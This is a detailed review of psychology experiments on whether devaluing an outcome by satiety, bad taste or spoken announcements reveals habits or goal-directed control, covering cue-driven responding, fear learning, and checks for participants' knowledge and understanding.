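Separate research on stress has used both satiety and bad taste in closely related tasks. In two experiments by Schwabe and Wolf (2009, 2010), people chose between symbols on a screen to receive small amounts of chocolate milk or orange juice. They then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. To induce stress, an experimenter watched and filmed some participants while they held a hand in ice water, either before they learned the task (2009) or after the meal (2010). In the test, unstressed people chose the symbol for the sated flavour less often, while stressed people chose it as often as the other. Schwabe and Wolf concluded that stress makes people rely on habit.

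Buabang, Boddez and colleagues doubted this in *The Role of Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes in Food Consumption Under Stress* (2023). Someone under stress may choose chocolate milk for comfort even on a full stomach, and would then be pursuing a goal that the meal had not removed. A foul-tasting drink should not offer comfort, so they ran a similar experiment but devalued one of the drinks by mixing it with polysorbate 20, an odourless additive that tastes bad. Because the devaluation had worn off before the test in an earlier attempt, they had participants drink more of the bad-tasting drink during the twenty-minute wait after the ice water.

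Both the stressed and the unstressed participants chose the symbol for the spoiled drink less often than the symbol for the other drink. The treatment had reduced their rated desire for the spoiled drink from about 79 to 28 on a scale of 0 to 100, while their desire for the other drink was still about 75.

But people kept choosing the spoiled drink. Across both groups, they picked its symbol 62% of the time, compared with 72% for the other drink, where chance was 50%. In a final phase the machine delivered the drinks again, and the figures were 60% and 73%. The sample was also highly selected, because Buabang and colleagues analysed only 68 of the 158 people who completed the experiment. They removed those who did not want the drinks enough at the start or had not learned to choose them. The experiment shows that stressed people can still take the taste of a drink into account, but it gives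 no reason to think that bad taste changes behaviour as much as a message about money does.

Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, kept the satiety method and repeated both of Schwabe and Wolf's experiments as exactly as they could, with Schwabe's help and larger samples of 80 and 95. Participants ate about as much as in the original studies, and their hunger fell from 57 to 8 out of 100 in one experiment and from 60 to 12 in the other. But neither the participants stressed with ice water nor the unstressed ones distinguished between the devalued and the valued drink in the test. The experiments therefore could not show whether stress disrupts goal-directed action, because even the unstressed participants showed no sign of it.

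The way the meal changed people's tastes may be part of the trouble. In the repeat of the 2009 study, participants found both drinks less pleasant after the meal, and their ratings of the two did not differ significantly before the test. In the repeat of the 2010 study, participants found the drink with the sated flavour less pleasant than the other, but their choices did not reliably reflect this. Smeets and colleagues suggest that the meal may have reduced the desire for food without making the drinks less enjoyable. Participants had also filled up on pudding or oranges, whereas the symbols delivered milk or juice. Someone who has had enough chocolate pudding may still enjoy a millilitre of chocolate milk. In the taste-aversion experiment, by contrast, people had tasted the additive in the drink itself.

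### Does satiety fail, or do words make people think?

These studies fit the view that satiety devalues food too weakly for a test to distinguish habit from desire. In support, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite research on smokers, who kept responding for cigarettes after smoking their fill. The smokers knew the craving would return and wanted cigarettes for later, whereas a rat in a test chamber cannot save pellets.

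Pool and colleagues can answer that the meal made the eaten snack less pleasant at every site. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that average liking can fall even when many people's liking barely changes, and their reanalyses show that these individual differences matter. They also find it implausible that habits could reach full strength in a single day, since a habit by definition grows with repetition. This second objection is weaker, because a test that detects only whether a habit controls the response could miss further growth in a habit that already does.

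Both sides accept that a sated person may have no reason to stop pressing. Pool and colleagues write that earning unwanted snacks had no downside for participants beyond the slight effort of pressing a key, and recommend that future experiments add a downside to each response. This problem is separate from weak satiety, because even a person who had lost all interest in M&Ms could keep pressing for them out of boredom, and their ratings would still show that the devaluation had fully succeeded.

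The rival explanation for the results in Málaga is that telling participants about a change in value encourages deliberate control. They are told just before the test that something important has changed, which prompts them to work out what to do. Fullness sets in gradually, without such a prompt. De Wit and colleagues considered this explanation when their slips-of-action experiment failed to produce habits. They suspected that an abstract announcement might depend so heavily on goal-directed thinking that it would override any habits formed through practice, and they turned to satiety partly for that reason. On this view, the satiety studies could have detected real habits that the message in Málaga suppressed.

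Vázquez-Millán and colleagues respond that the tasks that have most convincingly shown habits growing with practice also used explicit instructions, so instructions alone can't explain why their participants behaved so sensibly. But those tasks gave people very little time to respond, while the Málaga test had no time limit. People may act out of habit despite an instruction when they have to hurry, but follow the instruction when they have time to think. So although the reply shows that instructions do not always prevent habits from appearing, it does not show that telling people an outcome is worthless would have the same effect as letting them eat their fill of it in a self-paced test.

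The experiment by Gillan and colleagues described in the previous section is better evidence against a simple version of the rival explanation. Many of their participants understood the announcement but kept playing for the useless coin, so telling people that an outcome is worthless evidently does not guarantee that they will think through the consequences.

Gillan's participants also had little to lose. Continuing to play wasted a cent, whereas pressing for gold in Málaga appeared to reduce a payment of several euros. Switching from a meal to a message thus also replaced food with money, and gave people a reason to avoid the outcome rather than just less appetite for it. Either change could have made more people stop, even if the words themselves had no special effect.

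### The missing comparison

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to different devaluation methods while keeping everything else the same. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues acknowledge that they had no satiety group and that the different rewards make comparison harder. They also did not ask for pleasantness ratings before the message, so they could not measure how much each person's liking fell. Buabang and colleagues state that they did not compare bad taste with satiety directly, and that the two methods may work through different mechanisms.

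A direct comparison would train everyone in the same way to earn the same two snacks. One group would then eat one of the snacks to satiety, and another would taste a spoiled sample of it. A third would read that the experimenters would no longer hand out that snack, so pressing for it earned nothing. A fourth would read that earning that snack would reduce their payment each time. The difference between the third and fourth groups would show how much the effect of the instructions depends on a penalty. The experiment in Málaga could not separate the effect of the penalty from that of words. The coin task in *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* comes close to the third condition, because its experimenters devalue a coin by telling participants that its piggy bank is full.

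If the only difference is that satiety devalues the snack less than words do, people who report the same loss of interest in it should cut back equally, however they lost it. If words also prompt deliberate control, people who read a statement should cut back more than sated people with the same ratings. Another sated group could read a reminder to think about which snack they want that doesn't mention the snacks' value. If this group cut back as much as the people told the snack was worthless, the prompt to think would be enough to produce the larger reduction.

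The two Amsterdam tests also need to be run in both orders, with half of the sated participants starting with the free test and half with the test in which they are told to respond only for the snack they prefer. Both tests need to use the same pictures, pace and number of trials. Without these controls, we can't attribute the difference between free and instructed pressing to the instruction.

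## Choosing what to measure: responses that words change and responses they leave alone

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers measured how often people pressed a key or chose a symbol. People also respond in ways they may not choose. A cue for a snack can push them towards the snack, a picture that predicts a shock can make them sweat, and both can change brain activity. When an outcome loses its value, some of these responses change and others barely do. The effect of telling people that an outcome is worthless therefore depends partly on which response researchers measure.

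### How a cue boosts an action

In Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, a cue that predicts an outcome tends to increase an action that earns the same outcome, even though the cue played no part in learning the action. Allman, DeLeon and colleagues studied this effect using a game in which adults played stockbrokers (*Learning Processes Affecting Human Decision Making*, 2010).

The training had two separate parts. In the first, participants watched symbols that stood for companies. Each symbol appeared for four seconds, followed by a Mexican dollar, a Hong Kong dollar or nothing, depending on the company. In the second, participants no longer saw the symbols and learned to earn money with three keys. Nine presses of one key earned a Mexican dollar, nine presses of another earned a Hong Kong dollar, and the third key earned nothing.

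In the test, each symbol reappeared for eight seconds. Participants could press any key, and the screen no longer showed what they earned. They had never practised pressing a key in response to a symbol, but they pressed more for a currency when the symbol belonged to a company that traded in it than when it belonged to a company that traded in the other currency.

This boost has two main explanations. The symbol may bring the Mexican dollar to mind, and that thought may then trigger the key press automatically, whatever the dollar is worth. Or participants may reason that a Mexican company makes Mexican dollars easier to earn at that moment, and press the key because they want the dollars. Devaluing the currency should remove the boost if participants are reasoning this way, but not if the boost is automatic. Researchers therefore often devalue one outcome after training and check whether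 its cue still has an effect.

### Cigarettes, snacks and currencies

Satiety has mostly not reduced the boost from cues. Hogarth and Chase (2011) had smokers smoke a cigarette before the test. The smokers craved cigarettes less and worked less for them, but a cue for cigarettes increased their responding as much as before. Watson, Wiers, Hommel and de Wit (2014) found the same with snacks, even though participants ate their earned snacks straight after the test.

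Allman and colleagues devalued one of their two currencies by announcement. Participants saw an on-screen alert that the currency had crashed, that they could not exchange what they had already earned in it, and that this money was worthless. The experimenter read the alert aloud and added that the participants had lost about 15 US dollars, although everyone received the full amount in the end. In a second test, symbols for the other currency still increased pressing of the key that earned it, but symbols for the worthless currency no longer reliably increased pressing of its key.

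This is almost the reverse of the result with smokers, who worked less for cigarettes overall but still responded to the cue as usual. In the stockbroker game the cue lost its effect, while the overall drop in pressing for the worthless currency could have been due to chance. Allman and colleagues excluded three people who had not responded in the second test. With only 16 people left, the analysis could easily have missed an overall drop or a small remaining boost from the cue.

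Eder and Dignath (2016), in *Asymmetrical effects of posttraining outcome revaluation*, did find a remaining boost in a larger pair of experiments. They used three African currencies, each with an exchange rate of 50 dollars to one euro. After training, they announced that one currency was now worthless, another had doubled in value and the third had not changed.

Before the announcement, the 27 people in the first experiment pressed the key for the first currency about 34 times when they saw one of its own symbols, and about 8 times when they saw a symbol that belonged to no currency. After the announcement, they pressed it about 13 and 7 times. The boost from the currency's own symbols shrank from about 25 presses to about 7, but was still statistically reliable. The instructions had required participants to press several times per symbol, which could have kept the numbers up, so Eder and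 Dignath dropped this requirement in a second experiment with 45 people. In that experiment, the boost fell from about 5 presses before the announcement to just under 2 after it, and was again reliable.

One possible reason the results differed from the earlier study's is that Allman's participants believed they had lost all their savings in the currency, whereas Eder and Dignath paid participants their earnings before announcing the new rates. The currency's new value was the same in both studies.

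Doubling a currency's value made people press more for it overall but did not increase the boost from its symbols. If the boost simply followed the outcome's value, it should have grown. It may not have grown because people were already pressing close to their limit, although Eder and Dignath point out that response rates still varied widely.

### A foul drink to swallow or take home

A sufficiently unpleasant experience can also eliminate the boost. In *Cue-elicited food seeking is eliminated with aversive outcomes following outcome devaluation*, Eder and Dignath (2015) taught people which spices were in a red and a yellow lemonade, and which keys earned each lemonade. They then made one of the drinks taste bad with polysorbate 20, the additive that Buabang and colleagues later used, and had participants taste both.

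After each half of the test, the 23 people in the first experiment had to drink the lemonade they had earned. Before one lemonade was spoiled, they pressed the matching key about 16 times when they saw an ingredient of a lemonade and 11 times when they saw a spice that belonged to neither. Afterwards, they pressed for the spoiled lemonade 3.5 times when they saw one of its ingredients and 3.2 times when they saw a neutral spice, so its ingredients had almost stopped increasing pressing. Ingredients of the other lemonade still increased pressing for it.

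The second experiment was the same, except that the experimenters promised to bottle the lemonade for participants to take home. The 26 people in the analysis again pressed very little for the spoiled drink, but this time its ingredients raised their pressing from 3.2 to 6.9. This increase was about as large as the one for the unspoiled lemonade.

The evidence that the boost came back is weak. The effect was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and Eder and Dignath did not compare the two experiments directly. In their later review, *Expected Value of Control*, they write that the boost returned only in the second half of the test, but the original analysis found no reliable difference between the halves.

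If the result is real, it probably matters that people could pour a bottle away at home, whereas in the laboratory an experimenter was waiting for them to empty the cup, and only one person refused. The participants with bottles had little to lose by earning something they didn't want, as in the free-operant snack studies, where satiety was often too weak a reason to stop pressing.

It is also odd that the pictures affected pressing at all, because participants had been told in the instructions that the pictures made no difference to how much lemonade a press earned. They may not have believed this, or they may have followed the pictures without a reason.

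### Was there room to see a difference?

Seabrooke, Hogarth and colleagues, in *Goal-directed control in Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, argue that the usual design makes it hard to see whether devaluation weakens a cue's boost to responding. Suppose that after a meal of popcorn, someone presses the chocolate key 80% of the time when no cue is on the screen. A chocolate cue can then raise chocolate presses by at most 20 points, while a popcorn cue could raise popcorn presses by up to 80. If each cue raises presses of its own key by 15 points, the boosts look equal, but the chocolate cue's true effect may be much larger because chocolate presses were already near their maximum.

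Seabrooke and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing each key with two foods. One key might earn crisps and popcorn, and the other cashews and nachos. The forty students who took part also learned which colour predicted which food. The experimenters then brushed one of each key's foods with a paste of ground cloves and oil, which participants found very unpleasant. Each key now earned one good food and one bad food, so nobody had a general reason to prefer either key.

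The colours for the good foods increased pressing on the matching keys. The colours for the clove-covered foods did not, and the data were about three and a half times as likely if there was no increase as if there was one. The colours for the clove-covered foods also reduced total pressing on the two keys, compared with periods when no colour was on the screen. Seabrooke and colleagues conclude that people follow a cue because they want the outcome it signals and think that outcome is available.

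All participants knew what each key earned before the test, but only 65% could still say so correctly by the end of the experiment. If they had mainly forgotten how to earn the spoiled foods, that could also have removed the boost. Such selective forgetting is unlikely, though, because the experimenters chose which foods to spoil at random and trained all four in the same way.

An earlier 2017 experiment from the same group showed two cues at once, one for a good food on one key and one for a spoiled food on the other. People mostly pressed for the good food. Watson and colleagues objected that seeing two cues together may encourage people to think about the choice, which is why the later experiment showed only one. In rats, however, Rescorla found in 1994 that a cue for a devalued food still boosted responding even though neither response had an advantage. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest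 that his devaluation was too weak, since the only sign of it was that the rats left some of the food uneaten.

### Strong devaluation as the rival explanation

The results with cues do not divide neatly into words and experience.

| Experiment | How the outcome lost value | Responding for it overall | Boost from its cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth and Chase | Smoking a cigarette | Fell | Unchanged |
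| Watson, Wiers, Hommel and de Wit | Eating to satiety | Fell | Unchanged |
| Allman and colleagues | Announcement of a crash, with savings lost | No reliable fall | No longer reliable |
| Eder and Dignath, currencies | Announcement of new exchange rates | Fell | Smaller, but still there |
| Eder and Dignath, lemonade drunk at once | Bad taste | Fell steeply | Gone |
| Eder and Dignath, lemonade to take home | Bad taste | Fell steeply | Still there |
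| Seabrooke and colleagues | Clove paste | Balanced by design | None found |

Foul lemonade and clove paste removed the boost at least as thoroughly as the announcements did, whereas satiety left it unchanged. This is evidence that words have no special effect on the boost. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, conclude that the boost disappears when the devaluation is strong and complete, and survives when it is weak. The smokers, for example, still responded for cigarettes at a rate above 40%.

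An experiment by Colwill and Rescorla (1990) supports this view. When they gave rats an aversion to sugar water in the usual way, by making them ill after they drank it, the cue for it still boosted responding. Rats trained this way can stop drinking before the aversion is complete. When the researchers instead put the sugar water directly into the rats' mouths during training, the cue no longer boosted responding.

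Eder and Dignath explain why the strength of a devaluation should matter with a theory that people override an automatic tendency only when the benefit justifies the mental effort. On this theory, people resist pressing for a drink that will taste disgusting, but not for a snack that has become slightly less appealing. The theory also explains why doubling a currency's value had no effect, since nobody has a reason to resist pressing for something better. Eder and Dignath acknowledge that they fitted this explanation to results they already knew, but it also makes the new prediction that the boost should return even after a strong devaluation if the test is demanding enough.

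The difficulty is how to measure a devaluation's strength without looking at the boost itself. The overall drop in pressing fails as a measure in the lemonade experiments. People who had to drink the spoiled lemonade pressed for it about 17% as often as for the other one. The figure was about 13% for people who could take it home, yet only they still showed the boost. By this measure, the devaluation that left the boost in place was no weaker. Eder and Dignath can reply that a foul drink is less unpleasant to take home than to drink, but they did not ask participants how unpleasant they expected each to be.

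Strength may therefore explain the difference between satiety and clove paste, but nobody has shown that it explains all the differences in the table. The table also doesn't show whether words are weaker or stronger than experience, because no experiment devalued the same outcome in both ways and compared the boosts.

### Telling people what the cue means

Instructions can also target the cue rather than the outcome's value. Seabrooke, Hogarth and Mitchell told participants that the cues in the test would show which response would *not* earn a reward. The boost reversed, and participants tended to choose the other response. In a follow-up experiment described by Eder and Dignath, doing a second mental task at the same time eliminated the reversed effect but not the ordinary boost.

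The instruction therefore worked only while people had attention to spare. The ordinary boost needs less attention, and Eder and Dignath leave open whether this is because it is automatic or because "press the key that goes with the picture" is a very easy rule to follow. The experiment did not devalue any outcome, so it can't show whether people also need spare attention to keep ignoring a cue for a worthless one. But the result is a reason to test this, because a participant who responds correctly to an announcement in a quiet, unhurried test might not do so while thinking about something else.

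### Fear that people learned from words

Studies of fear can measure responses that people can't simply choose. In 2004 Olsson and Phelps taught three groups that a certain face meant an electric shock. One group received mild shocks together with the face, another watched someone else receive them, and the third was only told about them. The researchers measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly.

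All three groups reacted about equally strongly when they could see the face clearly. In other trials, another picture covered the face so quickly that people were not aware of having seen it. The groups that had received or watched the shocks still reacted, but the group that had only heard about them did not. Hearing about the shocks seemed to affect people's sweating only when they knew which face they were looking at.

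Olsson and Phelps studied how people acquire a fear. In *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, Atlas, Doll and colleagues (2016) examined whether words can change what people have learned from experience. Participants in a brain scanner saw two images, one of which came with a shock about a third of the time it appeared. The images swapped roles three times. The experimenters told 30 participants at the start which image came with shocks and later announced each swap, while another 38 had to learn the pairings and swaps from the shocks alone.

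After each announcement, both images appeared at least twice without a shock. Any change during this period had to come from the announcement, since participants had not yet experienced the new arrangement. Skin conductance reversed within this period, as participants began to sweat more at the previously safe image.

Atlas and colleagues also used a learning model to estimate how strongly people expected a shock after each image. In the model, the expectation *V* moves towards the actual outcome after every trial:

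*V*(new) = *V*(old) + α × (outcome − *V*(old))

The outcome is 1 for a shock and 0 for no shock, and α is the learning rate. Another parameter, ρ, describes how far the announcement swaps the expectations for the two images, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete swap. The best-fitting ρ was 0.94 for the informed group as a whole and 0 for the uninformed group. When the researchers fitted the model to each informed person separately, ρ averaged only 0.69 and varied widely, so the announcement probably changed some people's expectations more than others'.

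Announcements changed activity in the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, two brain areas involved in learning what is good and bad. Activity in the amygdala, which is important for detecting threats, instead followed the shocks that people had received. These main analyses covered the 20 people in each group who had reacted more strongly to the shock image by the end of the first block, but including everyone gave similar results. The evidence on the amygdala is weaker for the short period between the announcement and the next shock. Part of the right amygdala continued to respond as if nothing had changed, but the effect was not significant across the whole amygdala.

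The announcements changed which image people had to worry about, much as disconnecting an electrode changes which wrist is at risk, but they did not make the shock less unpleasant. A statement can therefore change an involuntary response before the person has any new experience, though it may not change every response at the same time. The review *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* reports that heart rate and pupil size can also reverse as soon as people hear about a swap. In the 2022 study *Instructions and experiential learning have similar impacts on pain and pain-related brain*, being told and learning from experience affected pain in similar ways but had different effects on other brain responses during reversals.

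### Pictures of food after a meal

Experience doesn't change every response either. In *Devaluation insensitivity of event related potentials associated with food cues*, Sambrook, Wills and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity from the scalps of hungry students who were playing for two foods they liked about equally. After each choice, a student saw a picture of either the food, which counted towards a chance to eat it later, or an empty plate or cupboard.

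Halfway through, the students ate one of the foods until they wanted no more. Their average rating of that food fell from 6.8 to 4.2 out of 10, while their rating of the other fell only from 6.7 to 6.0. They then kept playing for both foods and for money, and the option that was better for food was now worse for money. Before the meal, students chose the better option for each food 65% of the time. Afterwards, they did so 47% of the time for the food they had eaten and 56% for the other food.

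The brain's response to the pictures showed no such change. Between 240 and 340 milliseconds after a picture appears, food normally produces a different signal from an empty plate. This difference was as large for the sated food as for the other food. Sambrook and colleagues searched the rest of the scalp over the first 700 milliseconds and found no place or time where satiety clearly made a difference. In many places the data favoured no effect by a factor of up to about seven, the most their method could show with a sample of 76.

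Weak devaluation could partly explain this result too. A student who had completely lost interest in the sated food should have played for the money, and would then have chosen the better option for food much less than 47% of the time. A rating of 4.2 also suggests that many students would still have accepted a little more of the food. But satiety was strong enough to change ratings and choices, and it still had no detectable effect on the signal.

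The signal may also have had little to do with appetite. For more than a hundred trials, a picture of food had meant that the student had won, and an empty plate that they had lost. Students may still have enjoyed winning after they stopped wanting the prize. Sambrook and colleagues accept this possibility and cite two studies with different results. Huvermann and colleagues (2021) found that devaluing a food changed brain responses to its picture after 340 to 400 milliseconds. Luque and colleagues (2017) found an effect after 550 to 700 milliseconds with symbols that stood for points.

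### Measuring more than the decision

Instructions readily change deliberate choices, as the message about gold did in Málaga, but their effect on other responses varies more. They almost completely reversed sweating in one study, only reduced the boost from symbols of a worthless currency in another, and had little detectable effect on the amygdala. An experimenter who records only key presses after an instruction learns what participants decided to do, but can't assume their other responses to the outcome changed too.

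To find out whether words cause this unevenness or the devaluations were just too weak, researchers could spoil a drink for one group and tell another group that the drink will cost them money. They would adjust the penalty until both groups rated the drink equally low and chose it equally rarely, and then measure the boost from its cue. If the boost survived only in the instructed group, the method of devaluation would matter apart from its strength. If it disappeared in both groups, strength would be the better explanation. The researchers would have to take these measurements before anyone tasted the drink or lost money again, because after that the instructed group would also have learned from experience.

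## Checking that the participant used the outcome and did not just obey or misunderstand

A participant who keeps responding after being told that the outcome is worthless may be confused rather than acting from habit, and one who stops may only be obeying. Extra tests before, during and after the devaluation can rule out some of these explanations.

### What the participant knew beforehand

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder repeat acts such as hand-washing even though they often know the acts achieve little. *Disruption in the Balance Between Goal-Directed Behavior and Habit Learning* (Gillan, Papmeyer and colleagues, 2011) tested whether habit could explain this by giving 20 patients and 20 people without the disorder a slips-of-action task with fruit in boxes. The groups responded about equally often for fruit that still had value (77% for patients, 72% for the others), but patients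 responded to 64% of the boxes with devalued fruit, compared with 40% in the other group.

This may reflect what the patients didn't know about the outcomes rather than habit. A questionnaire asked which key opened each box and which fruit was inside, with a maximum average score of 2 for each. Patients knew the keys almost as well as the comparison group (1.56 against 1.68) but knew much less about the fruit (0.78 against 1.43). Patients who knew less about the fruit also tended to distinguish less between valued and devalued boxes, with a correlation of 0.61. Someone who doesn't know that the grape box contains cherries has no reason to stop opening it when cherries lose their value, even if they no longer want cherries.

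Gillan, Papmeyer and colleagues see this gap in knowledge as part of the problem, because they think patients fail to learn what their actions produce and so fall back on habit. But a person who wants points and can't remember the fruit may also decide to press for everything. One patient, "Mr. J", said that he had tried to do it all at first, found the test too fast, and then "just focused on getting the buttons right". This plan is scored as habit, but it was a sensible way to earn points. Of the 144 boxes in the test, 96 contained valued fruit and 48 contained devalued fruit, and each press for devalued fruit cost one point. If a correct press earned at least one point, someone who pressed the right key every time would have finished at least 48 points ahead.

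In *An Investigation of the Prerequisites to Goal-Directed Control*, Ironside (2023) followed this up by giving a modified version of the task to 114 adults with symptoms of the disorder. Their scores depended strongly on how well they had learned the relationships between cues, actions and outcomes. Ironside concluded that the disorder was linked more to trouble carrying out goal-directed actions than to habit.

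Before they devalue an outcome, experimenters should therefore test whether participants have the knowledge that the task requires. In the Málaga experiment with gold and diamonds, a mark on the screen showed which key to press, so participants only needed to know which picture led to which reward. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had them move a marker along an 11-point scale with one reward at each end, and excluded anyone who left it in the middle or moved it the wrong way. This standard was lenient, since moving the marker one point in the right direction was enough to pass. If participants have to choose the key themselves, the experimenter also needs a test without cues, such as the one with two open boxes. In the obsessive-compulsive disorder study, patients got 60% right on that test and the healthy comparison group got 72%, where guessing would give 50%, so even many of the healthy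 participants were poorly prepared for a devaluation test.

Retraining people who fail a knowledge test only partly solves the problem. In the experiment by Rafei and colleagues, it did not seem to make up fully for forgetting. Someone who gives the correct answer once after feedback may not remember it later, particularly under time pressure, so researchers should keep the scores from before retraining. The test also alerts participants that the outcomes are about to matter.

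### Whether the value changed for this person

The next check is whether the announcement changed the outcome's value for each participant. A fall in the average rating cannot show this. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues infer that a participant who rates gold and diamonds the same after the announcement probably missed or ignored it, and that one who rates gold higher probably misunderstood it.

A few people who do the reverse of what the instructions say can change a study's result. Rafei and colleagues gave 29 participants varying amounts of time to respond and found that they responded more for the devalued outcome when they had longer to think, the opposite of what a habit should produce. Much of this increase came from the two participants who reversed the instructions, both of whom had passed the knowledge test. Rafei and colleagues did not measure whether participants had devalued the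 outcome, and they recommend that future studies collect ratings or offer a direct choice between the two outcomes.

Even a participant who passes this check may not apply the new value during the test. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, showed this with a simulated animal that has no habits. It always plans, working out where each action leads and picking the best result. But it also sorts its experiences into separate situations, and what it learns in one doesn't carry over to another.

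The simulated animal first learns that pressing a lever brings a pellet and that eating the pellet is pleasant. Later, in different surroundings with no lever, pellets make it ill. The animal, which chooses its actions by planning, treats this as a new situation with its own rules. When the lever returns, it infers that it is back in the first situation, where pellets are pleasant, and presses as often as a simulated animal whose pellets were never paired with illness. When it gets pellets without a lever, it avoids them. An experimenter would see an animal that rejects the food but keeps working for it, which is the standard evidence for a habit.

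Some simplified arithmetic shows how this works. The model gives pleasure a value of 1 and illness a value of −3. If *q* is the planner's probability that it is in the situation where pellets cause illness, the expected value of getting and eating a pellet is:

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−3) = 1 − 4*q*

The planner should therefore work for pellets whenever *q* is below 0.25. For example, using invented probabilities, if the lever lowers *q* to 0.05, a pellet is worth 0.8 and the planner presses. If *q* is 0.6 without the lever, the same pellet is worth −1.4 and the planner leaves it. When the illness occurred in the same surroundings as the lever training, the simulated animals did press less.

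Garrett and colleagues simulated illness in animals, but people who are told that an outcome is worthless could make a similar separation. In the coin games described earlier, many participants did not collect the worthless coins in a four-second collecting task, but then kept playing the game to win them. They may have thought that the full container mattered for collecting coins but not for the game. To reduce this risk, an experimenter could put the value check inside the test, with a choice between the two outcomes every few trials on the same screen.

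### Crossing out the cue

A participant can know the outcomes and accept their new values but still respond for devalued ones, because they forget which outcomes the experimenter crossed out or struggle to hold back a response. To detect this, many slips-of-action studies include a control test in which the crosses appear on the cues instead of the outcomes. In the fruit version, a cross on the grapes means "do not open the box with grapes on its door", so the participant can obey without remembering what the box contains.

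In *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control*, Linnebank, Kindt and de Wit (2018) kept everything else the same in the two tests. Half the participants took the outcome test first, and the other half took the cue test first. Each test is scored in the usual way, as the difference between the two response rates in percentage points, so 100 is perfect and 0 means the participant made no distinction.

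The percentages below are invented. In each pair, the first is for boxes the participant should open and the second is for boxes they should leave alone.

| Participant | Outcome test | Outcome score | Cue test | Cue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 92% and 12% | 80 | 95% and 7% | 88 |
| Ben | 90% and 70% | 20 | 94% and 9% | 85 |
| Carla | 88% and 68% | 20 | 90% and 66% | 24 |
| David | 30% and 10% | 20 | 34% and 12% | 22 |

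Anna must have used what she knew about the contents of the boxes, because she could not have worked out from the doors alone which ones to leave shut. Her score doesn't show that she cared about the fruit, since she could have been obeying the rule about crosses.

Ben, Carla and David have the same outcome score for different reasons. Ben can remember crosses and hold back when the cross is on the door. He has trouble only when he has to work out what is inside. Carla has nearly as much trouble with the doors, so her outcome score is weak evidence of how well she uses outcomes. She may be impulsive, forgetful or ignoring the crosses. David hardly responds to anything and may have misunderstood the task or lost interest. Ironside warns that a difference score can't distinguish someone who responds to everything from someone who responds to almost nothing, so researchers need to report both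 percentages.

In the cue test, Ben easily withheld the same key presses for the same boxes, so his trained responses are not hard to stop when he has a clear reason. It is therefore more likely that the outcome gives him too weak a reason to stop, or that he remembers it too late, than that he has a strong habit. If he failed the knowledge test, he probably never learned what was in the boxes. If he passed it, he may be too slow to recall the fruit within a second and may make the trained response instead.

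The opposite result, a good outcome score with a poor cue score, is hard to explain by a lack of ability, because the outcome test requires everything the cue test does and also some memory. The participant may have misread the crosses in the cue test as referring to the contents, or been tired by the time they took it.

Gillan, Papmeyer and colleagues did not run a cue test, but some of their boxes provide a rough substitute. A third of the boxes had the same fruit on the door as inside, so a participant who saw a crossed-out melon could leave the melon box shut. On these boxes the patients' difference score was 41 and the comparison group's was 56. On ordinary boxes, where the fruits differed, the scores were 7 and 26. The patients were 15 points behind when they didn't need to remember the contents and 19 points behind when they did. The researchers found no reliable sign that the group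 difference depended on the type of box. Part of the patients' difficulty may therefore have been general, like Carla's.

The remaining boxes came in pairs. One had an orange on the door and a pineapple inside, and the other had the reverse. Anyone who thought the crosses referred to the fruit on the door would usually open the wrong box. Patients responded to 74% of the devalued boxes in these pairs and 67% of the valued ones. Patients acting purely out of habit would respond to both equally often, so a few may have misread the crosses, although a gap this small could also be chance.

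Westwater, Murley and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing cerebral metabolite profiles in anorexia and bulimia nervosa*, ran all three tests with 85 women, 55 of whom had an eating disorder. The patients did about as well as the other women on knowledge of outcomes and actions, on the outcome test and on the cue test. The knowledge and cue results make it unlikely that better self-restraint had made up for poorer knowledge in the patients, a possibility that the outcome test alone would have left open.

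### Testing the same people early

Another way to rule out misunderstanding is to devalue an outcome once after brief training and again after long training. Gillan and Robbins (2014), in *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder*, describe a study that did this with patients, using the foot-pedal shock procedure. According to de Wit and colleagues, the first test came after three trials with each warning picture, and patients responded to the disconnected electrode as appropriately as the comparison group did. After another 30 trials per picture, patients kept pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist more than the comparison group did.

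This is better evidence for habit than the fruit study. The early test showed that patients understood what a disconnected electrode meant and could stop pressing. The groups also did not differ in how much they sweated at the warning pictures, how likely they thought a shock was, or how well they knew the arrangement.

Still, two people who see the same small risk of a shock may reasonably act differently if one of them dreads shocks more. Gillan and Robbins discuss a similar view of the disorder, in which patients persist on purpose because they judge the possible harm from stopping to be too great. They argue instead that patients mostly value things as others do but can't control their actions accordingly. An experimenter can ask participants why they pressed. In *Threat reversal learning and avoidance habits in generalised anxiety disorder*, participants rated their urge to respond and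 their efforts to suppress it, then explained their behaviour. "Just in case" suggests a purpose, while "my foot moved before I thought" suggests a habit. But people may invent a reason after the fact, and Gillan and Robbins propose that patients' fears may partly be explanations for compulsions they already have.

### Too little time to suppress a trained response

The checks so far mainly help explain why someone keeps responding. If everyone stops, it can still be useful to know whether they have lost the trained response or are holding it back. Researchers can test this by giving participants less time or occupying their attention.

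Hardwick and colleagues (2019) trained participants to press one of four keys for each of four pictures. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and another for about 40 trials. Both groups then learned that two of the pictures had swapped keys. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* reports that the well-practised group pressed the old keys more often than the other group when they had little time to respond, but not when they had more than 600 milliseconds. The group with little practice is needed for comparison because anyone makes mistakes when rushed. However, this experiment changed the correct keys without devaluing any outcome.

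Rafei and colleagues applied the same kind of time pressure to both sorts of change. Participants had to respond in time with a tone, and the coloured building appeared between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds before it. People who had learned new responses for two buildings chose correctly 64% of the time for those buildings and 89% for the others when they had less than half a second to respond. They used the old response 28 percentage points less often when they had more than 1.1 seconds.

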